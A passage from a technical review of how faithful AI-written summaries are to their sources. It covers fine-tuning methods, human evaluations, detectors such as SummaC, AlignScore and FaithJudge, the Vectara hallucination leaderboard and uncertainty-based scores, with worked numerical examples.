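In 50 human comparisons, the summaries with this adjustment were more faithful in 9 cases, less faithful in 4 and equally faithful in 37. Iyer and Caragea call the improvement significant, but if the adjustment made no difference, 13 untied comparisons would split at least this unevenly about 27% of the time. The adjusted summaries also contained half as many of the new words found in the reference summaries. A control with the same amount of copying would show whether the method improves faithfulness beyond the effect of copying more.

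Training can also target the unfaithful words themselves. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, had four small language models summarise news articles and chat dialogues, and GPT-4o marked the unfaithful passages. The models then trained normally on the clean summaries, while the marked words in the others served as negative examples. Their most effective method, unlikelihood training, adds a penalty for each marked word to which the model gives probability p:

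penalty = −ln(1 − p)

If "free" is a marked word, its penalty is 2.30 when p is 0.90 and 0.16 when p is 0.15. The penalty vanishes as p approaches zero, so training stops lowering p once the model avoids the word. Gradient ascent, a rival method, uses ln p instead, which falls without limit, so training keeps lowering p. This may be why unlikelihood training was more stable when Huang and colleagues varied the weight of the negative examples. They also tried subtracting the changes to a model's weights that it learns from unfaithful summaries. All three methods improved automatic faithfulness scores.

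Error rates also differed widely between models. Before this training, GPT-4o found an unfaithful passage in 64% to 83% of the summaries by Llama 3.2 1B, depending on the dataset, but in only 17% to 30% of those by Llama 3.1 8B.

### Copied and rewritten summaries from language models

Gilhuly and Shahzad (2025), in *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries*, compared TextRank, an extractive method, with language models on 6,370 short BBC articles. TextRank copies the two sentences most similar to the rest of the article. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to split every summary into separate facts and check whether each was true according to the article. To test the reliability of these checks, they also used it to compare the facts with the summary they came from, which should support all of them.

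| Summariser | Facts judged true of the article | Facts judged true of the summary itself |
|---|---|---|
| TextRank | 0.879 | 0.888 |
| BART | 0.876 | 0.867 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.899 | 0.931 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.874 | 0.921 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.872 | 0.906 |
| Falcon 40B | 0.854 | 0.910 |
| BBC journalists | 0.686 | 0.939 |

Facts from copied sentences should nearly always be true of the article, so most of TextRank's shortfall must come from the judge's errors. TextRank scores almost the same on the article as on its own summaries, whereas the four language models score 0.03 to 0.06 lower on the article. A few errors introduced by rewriting would produce such a gap, but the judge's errors are larger than the gap. Gilhuly and Shahzad likewise conclude that small differences between the systems cannot establish a ranking. The models are also old, and a judge that checks facts one by one may miss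 misleading links between sentences.

Human evaluations of newer models mostly report ratings instead of error rates. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human-written reference summaries with summaries by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5. On scales from 1 to 5, the references scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for faithfulness and informativeness, while annotators found the GPT and Claude summaries more coherent. The rating gap shows that the models still had room to improve, but it doesn't measure how many of their summaries contained an error.

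Human writers ranked first in this test, whereas the BBC journalists ranked last in Gilhuly and Shahzad's. Part of the difference comes from the definition of faithfulness. When Liu and colleagues checked claims only against the source, human summaries scored below the models' average on the science news dataset, one of five. Their scores recovered when the check also accepted outside evidence, because human writers had often added true background information.

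Smaller studies also find unsupported additions in recent output:

- *Faithful by Design* (2026) covers summaries of clinical trials by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. One annotator scored 51 of them on six aspects of faithfulness, and unsupported claims were the worst problem. The summaries also tended to present results in a favourable light, which resembles the misleading selection found in extractive summaries.
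- *AraHalluEval* (2025) had people label Arabic summaries. The best model, Allam, had an average hallucination score of 0.215, and the most common problems across models were fabrication and inconsistency with the source.
- *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) gives actual error rates, but for answers to questions about a set of documents. It found hallucinations in 6 of 15 answers from ChatGPT, 4 of 10 from Gemini and 2 of 15 from NotebookLM, a Google tool that cites passages from the user's documents. With so few answers, the differences between the tools are uncertain.

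### Reasoning before summarising

Models that reason before they answer could in principle check a summary against its source. Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, tested three such models (o1, o3 and GPT-5) against GPT-4.1 with a plain prompt and with eight prompting strategies. They used 100 documents from each of eight datasets. GPT-5 had the best average scores on two automatic measures of faithfulness.

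People rated summaries from five systems, and GPT-5 again came first for faithfulness, with 4.42 out of 5. The lowest rating, 3.98, went to a strategy where GPT-4.1 first extracts the key sentences and then uses them to help write a summary. In one example, about cutting vegetables into sticks, the extraction left out the final cut, so the instructions were incomplete. Extracting sentences first therefore does not make a rewritten summary as faithful as the sentences themselves.

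Copying may explain part of GPT-5's lead. Yuan and Zhang found that the reasoning models were relatively extractive but did not compare them with a control that copies equally often.

More reasoning did not reliably make summaries more faithful. GPT-5's AlignScore fell as its reasoning effort rose from minimal to high. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, AlignScore on scientific papers rose from 0.88 without reasoning to 0.98 with a budget of 256 tokens, then fell to 0.75 with 1,024 tokens. SummaC, the other automatic measure of faithfulness, was highest at 1,024 tokens. Yuan and Zhang suggest that a model can "over-think" the source and fill gaps that aren't there, but because the two measures disagree, they can't show whether this explanation is right.

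### Human labels can hide errors

Most human-labeled collections have a single label per summary, and annotators are supposed to label a summary unfaithful if any sentence in it is unsupported. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) suspected in *Averaging Bias* that annotators instead accept summaries that are mostly right.

The test used five language models to judge every sentence in four collections. If one sentence in three is wrong, the minimum of the sentence labels is 0 and their mean is 0.67. An annotator who follows the strict rule should agree with the minimum. In two of the collections, the human labels correlated better with the mean than with the minimum for all five judges. In the other two, this was true for three of the five.

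All five judges flagged a sentence in between 2% and 40% of the summaries that people had labelled faithful, depending on the collection. An annotator checked 78 of the flagged sentences and found that 61 were unfaithful. This suggests that, in the collection with the 40% share, about three in ten summaries labelled faithful contain an error.

The two main studies of extractive and older abstractive summaries are less prone to this bias. Pagnoni and colleagues collected a label for each sentence, and the annotators of the 1,600 extractive summaries had to look for five specific problems and point to the words at fault. Overall ratings of recent models could be more affected, so a high average rating does not rule out frequent small errors.

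### Which comparison holds

If a summary is faithful when the source entails everything in it, summaries that copy whole sentences have had the lowest measured error rate, with errors in at most about 5% of news summaries. All the abstractive systems in FRANK had much higher error rates, although their figures also include unclear pronouns and bad grammar. Copying is probably still more faithful than rewriting by current language models, but this hasn't been measured, because none of the studies above had people apply this definition to copied and rewritten summaries of the same documents.

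In 2021, extractive summaries already had only a small advantage over those from the better abstractive systems if readers also had to be able to tell what each sentence referred to. That advantage may since have disappeared, because a model that rewrites the Everest article can replace "That's why" with the actual reason. Copying the opening sentences is still the safest extractive choice for news, but they may leave out what a particular reader needs.

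Neither extractive nor abstractive summaries are inherently more factual. An extractive summary repeats any mistakes in the text it copies, and an abstractive one can add true background information as well as made-up claims.

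## Checking a summary against its source

People can read only a small share of the summaries that language models write, so researchers have built detectors that check a summary against its source and return a score or a verdict. Unlike agreement measures, these detectors can catch an error that the model repeats in every sample. The detectors in this section are meant for rewritten text, whereas ExtEval looks for errors that arise when sentences are copied out of context.

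### Entailment, sentence by sentence

SummaC, which Laban and colleagues published in 2022, uses an entailment model to compare every sentence of the summary with every sentence of the source. It keeps the highest entailment probability for each summary sentence and averages these values to score the summary.

Suppose a summary of the ferry news has two sentences. The table shows plausible entailment probabilities for three sentences of the source.

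| Summary sentence | Source: the ferry stopped after engineers found a crack in its hull | Source: Coastline expects repairs to take three weeks | Source: a bus will carry passengers round the estuary | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers will go round the estuary by bus | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Coastline expects to repair the ferry's cracked hull in three weeks | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.30 |

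The score is (0.97 + 0.30) ÷ 2 = 0.64. Both summary sentences are faithful, but the one about the hull gets only 0.30 because it combines facts from two source sentences, neither of which entails it alone. Abstractive summaries often merge sentences like this, so the method is most likely to raise false alarms on heavily rewritten text.

Averaging causes the opposite problem. If four sentences of another summary score 0.97 each and a fifth, "Repairs should take two days", scores 0.02, the average is 0.78. The summary with the false sentence scores higher than the faithful one. A second version of SummaC learns from all the values in a row instead of using only the highest, but it still checks against only one source sentence at a time.

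The maximum is more likely to be mistakenly high when the source is long. If an unsupported sentence has a 0.1% chance of a mistakenly high entailment probability with any one source sentence, and these mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is 2% for a source of 20 sentences and 63% for a source of 1,000.

The quality of the entailment model matters too. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) reports that when summaries were first checked this way, in 2019, standard entailment datasets transferred poorly to the task. SummaC later outperformed measures of word overlap. But entailment scores can still correlate weakly with human judgement. On the 51 annotated clinical trial summaries in *Faithful by Design*, the best of three entailment-based scores had a rank correlation of only 0.30 with overall faithfulness. The correlations were weakest for unsupported claims, the worst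 problem in those summaries.

### Models trained to check summaries

FactCC is a classifier that reads a document and one summary sentence, then labels the sentence as consistent or inconsistent with the document. A program generates its training examples from sentences in news articles. Copied sentences and machine-made paraphrases are labelled consistent, and sentences with swapped names, numbers or pronouns, or with added negations, are labelled inconsistent. This makes training data easy to produce, but summarisers also make errors that don't resemble these alterations. FactCC can combine evidence from several sentences, but the model it builds on reads at most 512 tokens, so the end of a long article may be cut off.

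AlignScore, which Zha and colleagues published in 2023, is trained on several related tasks, including entailment, paraphrase detection and fact verification. It divides the source into chunks of about 350 tokens, compares each summary sentence with every chunk, keeps each sentence's highest score and averages these scores. The whole ferry story fits into one chunk, so the sentence about the cracked hull should now score well. In a long report, however, the crack and the repair time could be in different chunks, and the sentence would score poorly again.

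*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes two more detectors of this type. MiniCheck was trained on examples that GPT-4 wrote to contain hallucinations. HHEM, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model, comes from Vectara, which sells software for answering questions from documents. Most details of HHEM's training are confidential, but the open version was trained partly on the training portion of RAGTruth, the collection of outputs with human-marked unsupported passages, so it may perform better on the rest of RAGTruth than on other data.

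### Questions and answers

FEQA turns the summary into questions. A program hides a name or noun phrase in a summary sentence, and a language model writes a question that the hidden phrase answers. A second model answers the question from the source, and the program measures the word overlap between that answer and the hidden phrase.

For the ferry summary, hiding "free bus" could produce the question "How will passengers go round the estuary?" The answer from the source is "bus". All of its words appear in "free bus", but only half the words of "free bus" appear in it, so the usual overlap score, F1, is

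2 × 1 × 0.5 ÷ (1 + 0.5) = 0.67

The unsupported detail lowers the score by only a third. If the summary had instead used the harmless word "coach", the overlap would be zero, and the correct answer would look like an error. The result also depends heavily on which questions the program generates. "How much does the bus cost?" would expose the problem because the source doesn't answer it, but a program that hides noun phrases is unlikely to produce it.

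QuestEval addresses part of this by estimating whether a text can answer a question at all. It also writes questions about the source and checks whether the summary answers them, which tests for missing content. The final score combines both directions, so it isn't a pure measure of faithfulness. A summary that is right on every question about its own content but answers only 40% of the questions about the source gets

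2 × 1 × 0.4 ÷ (1 + 0.4) = 0.57

So a low score may mean that the summary is short. The method also depends on a chain of models, and a badly worded question or a wrong answer can make a faithful summary look unfaithful.

### A language model as judge

A language model can judge a summary if the prompt contains the source, the summary and an instruction to look for unsupported content. The judge may give one verdict on the whole summary, or a program may first split the summary into claims for the judge to check separately. In the ferry summary, checking "the bus is free" on its own makes the error hard to overlook. A judge that reads the full sentence may accept it because the rest is right.

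When a judge checks a summary in small units, its false alarms add up. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang and colleagues had an annotator label 492 sentences from 100 summaries without seeing the judges' verdicts. Qwen3-32B's labels differed from the annotator's on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the collection, and Llama 3.1 8B's on up to 29%. If a judge wrongly rejected 10% of faithful sentences, independently of one another, it would reject at least one sentence in 41% of faithful five-sentence summaries. The real share should be lower, since some of the disagreements are errors the judge missed rather than false alarms, but rejecting a summary because of a single rejected sentence still requires a very accurate judge.

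Judges can also fail completely on unfamiliar material. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) compared six detection methods on 600 answers from models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. The judge-based method gave higher hallucination scores to correct answers than to wrong ones. The answers were not summaries and the models were very small, so the result is mainly a reason to test a judge on labelled examples before using it.

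### Attention to the source

All the methods so far read only the finished text. Lookback Lens, which Chuang and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses the attention weights inside the model that writes the summary. These weights determine how much each earlier token contributes to the calculation of the next one. A modern model has hundreds of separate sets of weights, called attention heads. For each head, Lookback Lens calculates

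lookback ratio = (average weight on a prompt token) ÷ (average weight on a prompt token + average weight on a newly written token)

Suppose the prompt has 60 tokens and the model has written 20 tokens of the summary. If a head puts 60% of its attention on the prompt and 40% on the new text, its average attention per token is 0.01 for the prompt and 0.02 for the new text, and the ratio is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.02), or 0.33. A simple classifier takes the ratios of all heads, averaged over a passage, and estimates whether the passage is faithful. It has to learn which heads matter from labelled passages.

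The method uses attention because a model inventing a detail may rely more on its own recent words than on the document. But attention to the right passage doesn't guarantee a correct summary, since a model can attend to "three weeks" and still write "two days". The method also requires access to the model's internals. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* notes that companies offering their models only through an API do not provide this access.

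### FaithBench: summaries on which detectors disagree

Many older test collections contain summaries by systems such as BART and PEGASUS, whose errors may be easier to find than those of newer models. For *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 750 summaries, one by each of ten language models for each of 75 passages. They chose passages for which five popular detectors often disagreed, reasoning that detectors can already find the obvious errors. Some passages were designed to mislead, for example by combining information about two unrelated people in the same profession.

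Eleven annotators, most of them experts in hallucination detection, marked the suspicious passages in the summaries and gave each one of three labels:

| Label | Meaning | Ferry example |
|---|---|---|
| Questionable | People may disagree on whether it is a hallucination | Coastline "hopes" to finish repairs in three weeks |
| Benign | The source does not support it, but world knowledge, common sense or logic does | The bus is free, and Coastline's fare list confirms it |
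| Unwanted | It contradicts the source, or has no support in the source or outside it | Repairs should take two days |

A summary without any marks counts as consistent. The benign label largely matches what Ding and colleagues call out-dependent.

At least two annotators labelled every summary, first separately and then after discussing their differences. In the first round, agreement was sometimes as low as chance. After discussion, it reached 0.75 on Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) for telling consistent from unwanted summaries. It was lower, between 0.58 and 0.68, when the intermediate labels also counted.

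The next table shows the share of each model's summaries with at least one passage of the given kind.

| Model | Unwanted | Unwanted or questionable | Any label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40% | 53% | 67% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44% | 53% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% | 55% | 68% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48% | 61% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53% | 67% | 77% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 56% | 64% | 69% |
| Phi-3 mini | 65% | 75% | 80% |
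| Command R | 68% | 84% | 92% |
| Mistral 7B | 69% | 77% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73% | 79% | 85% |

These rates apply only to passages chosen for their difficulty, and all ten models are now old, but the results still show how much the ranking depends on what counts as an error. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ties for third place if only unwanted content counts, but drops to seventh if benign additions count too, because these were the worst fault in 21% of its summaries. With 75 summaries per model, the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo in the first column is only three summaries.

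### How well detectors did on FaithBench

Bao and colleagues measured detectors by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unfaithful summaries that the detector flags and the share of faithful summaries that it accepts. They counted summaries with unwanted or questionable content as unfaithful. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50%, however rare errors are.

RAGAS, which splits the summary into claims, had the highest balanced accuracy, 62.3%, with GPT-4o as the judge. GPT-4o reached 56.2% when it judged whole summaries with a simple prompt. The larger version of AlignScore and the open version of HHEM both had 52.0%. For nine of the 13 detectors, over 70% of the wrong verdicts were missed errors, where the detector accepted a summary with unwanted content. MiniCheck missed fewer errors but raised more false alarms.

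Detectors would score higher than this on ordinary summaries. If the five detectors used to select the material split three to two on a summary, at most three can be right, so their average accuracy on such summaries can't exceed 60%. But AlignScore and MiniCheck weren't used in the selection and still scored only 50% to 55%, so the summaries were hard for other detectors too.

Tamber and colleagues tested a similar set of detectors on FaithBench, older news summaries from AggreFact, the summaries in RAGTruth and meeting summaries from TofuEval. They left out FaithBench's benign and questionable cases, so their FaithBench figures are generally higher than Bao and colleagues'. For the language-model judges, the whole-summary columns show results from the better of two prompts.

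| Detector | Four-collection average, whole summary | Four-collection average, claims | FaithBench, whole summary | FaithBench, claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore (large) | 58.3% | 65.2% | 50.3% | 62.8% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 65.8% | 67.1% | 52.6% | 66.7% |
| MiniCheck (7B) | 73.5% | 71.2% | 55.7% | 60.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.6% | 67.8% | 60.9% | 60.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.4% | 72.3% | 66.6% | 58.9% |
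| GPT-4o | 77.4% | 73.0% | 65.9% | 65.3% |
| o3-mini | 76.2% | 72.1% | 68.8% | 67.4% |

Splitting the summary into claims helped AlignScore and Llama 3.1 8B considerably, but lowered the average for the strongest detectors. Short claims may help weak detectors find errors they would otherwise miss. Strong detectors may already find those errors in the full text, and do worse when claims are taken out of context. False alarms that accumulate over many claims could also explain the lower average. The advantage of splitting that Bao and colleagues found with GPT-4o therefore does not hold in general.

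The effect of the prompt's wording was also inconsistent. Bao and colleagues compared a simple prompt with one from Google's FACTS Grounding test that has the judge reason step by step. The FACTS prompt did worse for all four OpenAI models tested, by 0.7 to 4.0 percentage points, and they suggest that the reasoning led the models to wrong judgments. Tamber and colleagues used a different version of the FACTS prompt, which did better on FaithBench than their version of the simple one, by 3.4 points for GPT-4o and 5.5 points for o3-mini. Such differences can change which of two judges scores higher, so a single prompt is not enough to rank them.

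### FaithJudge: labelled summaries in the prompt

Tamber and colleagues' method, FaithJudge, gives the judge examples of errors in other summaries of the same article. Each article in FaithBench has ten summaries, so the prompt for judging one can include the other nine, along with the spans that annotators marked in them, the label for each span and the matching parts of the article. The judge then decides whether the tenth summary is consistent with the article.

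The gain was large for all but one judge. The table's middle column shows the best result from three prompts without labelled examples.

| Judge | Without labelled summaries | FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.9% | 60.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57.9% | 71.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.3% | 73.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.6% | 77.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 79.5% |
| o3-mini | 68.8% | 84.0% |

With o3-mini as the judge, FaithJudge flagged 322 of the 396 summaries with unwanted content (81.3%) and accepted 176 of the 203 consistent ones (86.7%), an average of 84.0%. More labelled examples mainly helped it find more errors and only slightly increased false alarms. Letting several models vote did not improve on o3-mini alone.

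The judge still missed most benign additions. When Tamber and colleagues had it choose among three labels (consistent, benign and unwanted), it labelled only 10 of the 84 benign summaries correctly and labelled 51 as consistent. They therefore used it only for yes-or-no verdicts. With benign and questionable summaries counted as unfaithful, its balanced accuracy on FaithBench was 77.6%, compared with 65.2% for the FACTS prompt without examples. On the RAGTruth summaries, the gain was smaller, from 80.3% to 84.9%.

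Part of the improvement may come from models making the same mistakes. If three labelled summaries misrepresent the same sentence of an article and the summary being checked does too, the judge can recognise the error without finding it independently. Labelled summaries are useful for testing new models on a fixed set of articles, but they don't help someone check a single summary of a new document, because people would first have to label several other summaries of it.

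FaithJudge also matched the ranking of the ten FaithBench models based on human labels more closely than Vectara's existing leaderboard did. Of the 45 pairs of models, FaithJudge reversed 6 and the leaderboard reversed 16.

The measured error rates still depended heavily on the judge. Tamber and colleagues had three models judge the same 511 summaries, answers and business descriptions from each of three models, with labelled examples in the prompt. The share they flagged was:

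| Model that wrote the text | Judge: o3-mini | Judge: Gemini 2.0 Flash | Judge: Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10.2% | 6.1% | 13.9% |
| o3-mini | 12.5% | 5.7% | 18.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 20.5% | 14.1% | 21.5% |

A ranking of models can be fairly stable across judges even when the error rates behind it are not. For o3-mini's texts, the highest error rate from the three judges is more than three times the lowest, yet all three placed Llama 4 Maverick last. There is no clear sign that the judges favoured their own texts, since Gemini ranked its own second.

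Tamber and colleagues noticed some mistakes in FaithBench's human labels, and *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that relabelling by people can substantially change evaluation results. Some of FaithJudge's apparent errors may therefore be correct verdicts on mislabelled summaries.

### What the Vectara leaderboard measures

The best-known public ranking of models by faithfulness is Vectara's Hallucination Leaderboard, which started in 2023. Each model summarises the same set of articles, and HHEM gives every summary a score between 0 and 1. A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination, and a model's hallucination rate is the share of its summaries below this limit. All summaries below the limit count equally, whether they contain one small error or ten large ones.

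The rate excludes articles that a model declines to summarise, so a model could lower its rate by refusing difficult ones. The leaderboard therefore also lists the share of articles each model summarised. The articles are secret, which makes it harder for developers to train on them but also prevents others from checking individual verdicts.

The original set had about 1,000 articles, with a median length of about 217 words. By August 2025 the best models were too close to tell apart. A copy of the table on Ecosyste.ms shows the leading models with rates of 0.6% to 1.1%, or about 6 to 11 summaries.

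In late 2025, Vectara replaced these articles with more than 7,700 new ones of up to 32,000 tokens. They cover ten fields, including law, medicine and finance, and about half are complex texts such as the technical manual of an electronic device. At launch, the rates were much higher:

| Model | Hallucination rate on the new articles |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 3.3% |
| GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-R1 | Above 10% |
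| Gemini 3 Pro | 13.6% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the lowest rate, with models from Mistral, DeepSeek and IBM close behind. Vectara expected higher rates because the articles are longer and harder, and within the new set the rates did rise with length and complexity. But the instructions to the models also changed, and now forbid inference and outside knowledge and limit the summary to 20% of the article's length. The detector seems to have changed too. Tamber and colleagues describe the earlier leaderboard as using the open version of HHEM, while the new one uses Vectara's commercial version, which DEV.co's *hallucination-leaderboard* page identified as HHEM-2.3 in May 2026. Comparing the old and new rates therefore can't show whether any model became less faithful.

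The effect of article length is also hard to interpret. Limiting a summary to 20% of its article's length allows 40 words for a 200-word article and 2,000 for a 10,000-word one, so summaries of long articles have more room for errors. HHEM may also make more mistakes on long sources, which most tests of detectors do not cover. Half of the FaithBench passages, for instance, have between 106 and 380 words.

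Several of the models with rates above 10% reason before they answer. They may introduce more errors, but they may also draw conclusions that a careful reader would accept and the new instructions forbid. A rate based on yes-or-no verdicts can't separate the two. Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that a model can also get a low rate by copying from the source.

Vectara has a commercial interest in the results because it sells HHEM. Its announcement of the new leaderboard recommends HHEM and a tool for correcting hallucinations. FaithBench and FaithJudge also come largely from Vectara's staff, but both report weak results for HHEM, which makes their findings about it more credible.

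### How detector errors distort a measured rate

The measured hallucination rate depends on two properties of the detector as well as on the true rate r. With t for the share of unfaithful summaries that it flags and f for the share of faithful ones that it flags by mistake,

measured rate = t × r + f × (1 − r)

On FaithBench, FaithJudge flagged 322 of 396 unfaithful summaries (t = 81.3%) and 27 of 203 faithful ones (f = 13.3%). If a model writes 1,000 summaries and 20 are unfaithful, a detector with these rates would flag about 16 of the 20, but also about 130 of the 980 faithful ones. The measured rate of unfaithful summaries would be 14.7% instead of 2%, and about eight in nine flagged summaries would be faithful.

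If another model had 40 unfaithful summaries, its measured rate would be 16.0%. It would have made twice as many errors, but the measured rates would barely differ.

A detector that misses most errors has the opposite effect. HHEM-2.1-Open flagged only about 8% of the FaithBench summaries with unwanted content and about 2% of the consistent ones, as calculated from its published scores on whole summaries. The table shows what each detector would measure with these error rates.

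| True rate | Measured with FaithJudge's error rates | Measured with HHEM-2.1-Open's error rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14.0% | 2.1% |
| 5% | 16.7% | 2.3% |
| 20% | 26.9% | 3.2% |
| 50% | 47.3% | 5.0% |

FaithJudge greatly overestimates the share of unfaithful summaries when they are rare, but is nearly right when half of the summaries are unfaithful. The open version of HHEM is closer when unfaithful summaries are rare, but underestimates their share when they are common. Both columns exaggerate these inaccuracies for ordinary summaries, because the detectors' error rates were measured on material that detectors disagree about, and HHEM was one of the detectors used to select it.

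The leaderboard's measured rates include any false alarms, so they limit how common false alarms can be. On the old articles, a model with a measured rate of 0.6% had false alarms on at most 0.6% of its summaries, so missed errors were the greater concern. On the new articles, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's rate was 3.3%, so at most 3.3% of its summaries were false alarms. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 13.6%. If HHEM wrongly flagged at most 3.3% of that model's faithful summaries, at least (13.6 − 3.3) ÷ (100 − 3.3) = 10.7% of its summaries must be unfaithful by HHEM's standard.

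But a detector may make more mistakes on one model's summaries than on another's. Suppose 2% of model A's summaries and 4% of model B's are unfaithful, and the detector catches 80% of the unfaithful summaries from each. It also wrongly flags 3% of A's faithful summaries, because A rewrites freely, but only 0.5% of B's, because B copies more. The measured rates are then 4.5% for A and 3.7% for B, so A ranks lower even though it is more faithful. Testing on more articles would not fix this, because the error is systematic.

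If t and f are known, one can solve the formula for the true rate:

r = (measured rate − f) ÷ (t − f)

For the 20 unfaithful summaries in 1,000, this gives (14.7 − 13.3) ÷ (81.3 − 13.3) = 2%. When unfaithful summaries are rare, the result is sensitive to small changes in f. If f were 12.3% instead of 13.3%, the same measured rate would imply a true rate of 3.5%.

A more direct approach is to have people check random samples of both the flagged and the accepted summaries from each model. In the same example, they would find errors in about 11% of the 147 flagged summaries and 0.4% of the 853 accepted ones, which again adds up to about 20. The accepted group needs the most checking, because a sample of 100 would usually contain no errors.

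## Whether uncertainty scores find unfaithful summaries

A source check compares a summary with the original document, whereas an uncertainty score uses the probabilities of the summary's tokens or compares the summary with other outputs the model could have produced. When a model answers from memory, disagreement between samples often means that it hasn't learned the fact. When it summarises, the facts are in its prompt, and every sample draws on the same document. Samples that agree may therefore all contain the same misreading of that document.

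### Four combinations of agreement and faithfulness

The ferry news can produce all four combinations:

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Samples agree** | All ten give three weeks for the repairs | All ten date the discovery of the crack to Monday |
| **Samples differ** | Five mention the 400 daily passengers, and five name the operator instead | Three of the ten call the bus free |

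The error about Monday is easy to miss. In the news item, the ferry stopped on Monday after engineers found the crack, so they may have found it on Sunday. A model that misreads this sentence once may well misread it every time, and all ten samples will then support the mistake. A good source check could still catch it, because the news item doesn't entail that engineers found the crack on Monday.

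How well agreement between samples separates right outputs from wrong ones depends on how often the samples differ in each group. Suppose 20 of 100 closed-book answers are wrong, and the samples differ for 16 of the wrong answers but only 8 of the 80 right ones. A score that records only whether the samples differ then has an AUROC of 0.85. Now suppose 20 of 100 summaries are unfaithful. If the samples differ for 10 of these because the model invents details, and for 40 of the 80 faithful ones because it selects different points, the same score has an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance.

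### Disagreement between extractive summaries

If a system copies whole sentences, its summaries of a document can differ only in which sentences they contain and in what order. The ferry news has four sentences, so there are six ways to choose two of them. A system that chose among the six pairs at random would have a semantic entropy of ln 6, or 1.79 nats, even though every sentence came from the source. The summaries would disagree because the system doesn't consistently rank some sentences as more important than others. That disagreement may be useful for finding omissions, but it is hardly a sign of unfaithfulness.

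Agreement between a system's outputs is no more reliable as a sign of faithfulness. An extractive system that always placed "That's why" after the wrong sentence of the Everest article would produce the same misleading summary every time. Many extractive algorithms involve no randomness, so they produce the same summary of an article on every run, and agreement measures can't rank their summaries.

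Much the same may be true of abstractive models that copy heavily, since most of the uncertainty Xu and colleagues measured on CNN/Daily Mail seemed to be about which sentence to copy.

### Disagreement under dropout

Gidiotis and Tsoumakas (2022), in *Should We Trust This Summary?*, produced different summaries by changing the model instead of sampling its tokens. Their method uses dropout, which switches off random parts of a neural network. Developers normally use it only during training, but Gidiotis and Tsoumakas left it on while BART and PEGASUS wrote 10 or 20 summaries of each text. They then measured disagreement with BLEU, a score for the overlap of short word sequences:

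disagreement = Σ (1 − BLEU(yᵢ, yⱼ))² ÷ (N(N − 1)), summed over all ordered pairs of different summaries

If three summaries have pairwise BLEU scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, their disagreement is (0.04 + 0.25 + 0.64) ÷ 3 = 0.31.

Discarding the half of the summaries with the most disagreement raised ROUGE-1, a measure of single-word overlap with the reference summary, on all three datasets:

| Dataset | Increase in ROUGE-1 |
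|---|---|
| Email subject lines (AESLC) | 30.6% to 36.0% |
| XSum | 12.2% to 15.8% |
| CNN/Daily Mail | 5.3% to 8.5% |

Gidiotis and Tsoumakas suggest that the gain was smallest on CNN/Daily Mail because its summaries are more extractive. The experiment didn't measure faithfulness, and a summary can differ from the reference just because it covers other points.

One of their examples of low uncertainty contains a serious factual disagreement. Ten summaries report that the football club Torquay United has signed new players, and their disagreement score is 0.38, compared with 0.96 for an example of high uncertainty. Nine mention a defender called Anderson, but they give him five different first names, and only three have the right one, Myles. The name has little effect on the score because the summaries share so much other wording.

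### Fourteen uncertainty methods and 31 quality measures

He et al. made the broadest comparison of uncertainty methods for summaries. Besides token probabilities and agreement measures, they tested scores based on dropout, the model's rating of its own output, and the text's distance from the training examples. The summaries came from BART, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5.

The researchers used 1,906 emails, 11,334 XSum articles and 100 dialogues with human labels. The email "summaries" are subject lines, which average only about four words. The contrasting results for sequence probability under ROUGE-L and SummaC, described earlier, therefore come from very short texts. The same pattern appears on XSum and with lexical similarity, an agreement measure:

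| Quality measure | Sequence probability, emails | Sequence probability, XSum | Lexical similarity, emails | Lexical similarity, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| SummaC | −0.13 | −0.07 | −0.14 | −0.12 |
| CTC (consistency) | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| UniEval (consistency) | 0.14 | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.48 |
| GPT-3.5, comparing with the source | 0.10 | −0.03 | 0.26 | −0.09 |

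Sequence probability was tested here on Llama 2 and lexical similarity on GPT-3.5. The last four quality measures are all meant to assess consistency, yet whether either uncertainty score appears to work on XSum depends on which measure is used. Both scores look good with UniEval, a trained evaluator that answers yes-or-no questions about a text, but are slightly worse than random with SummaC or GPT-3.5 as the judge.

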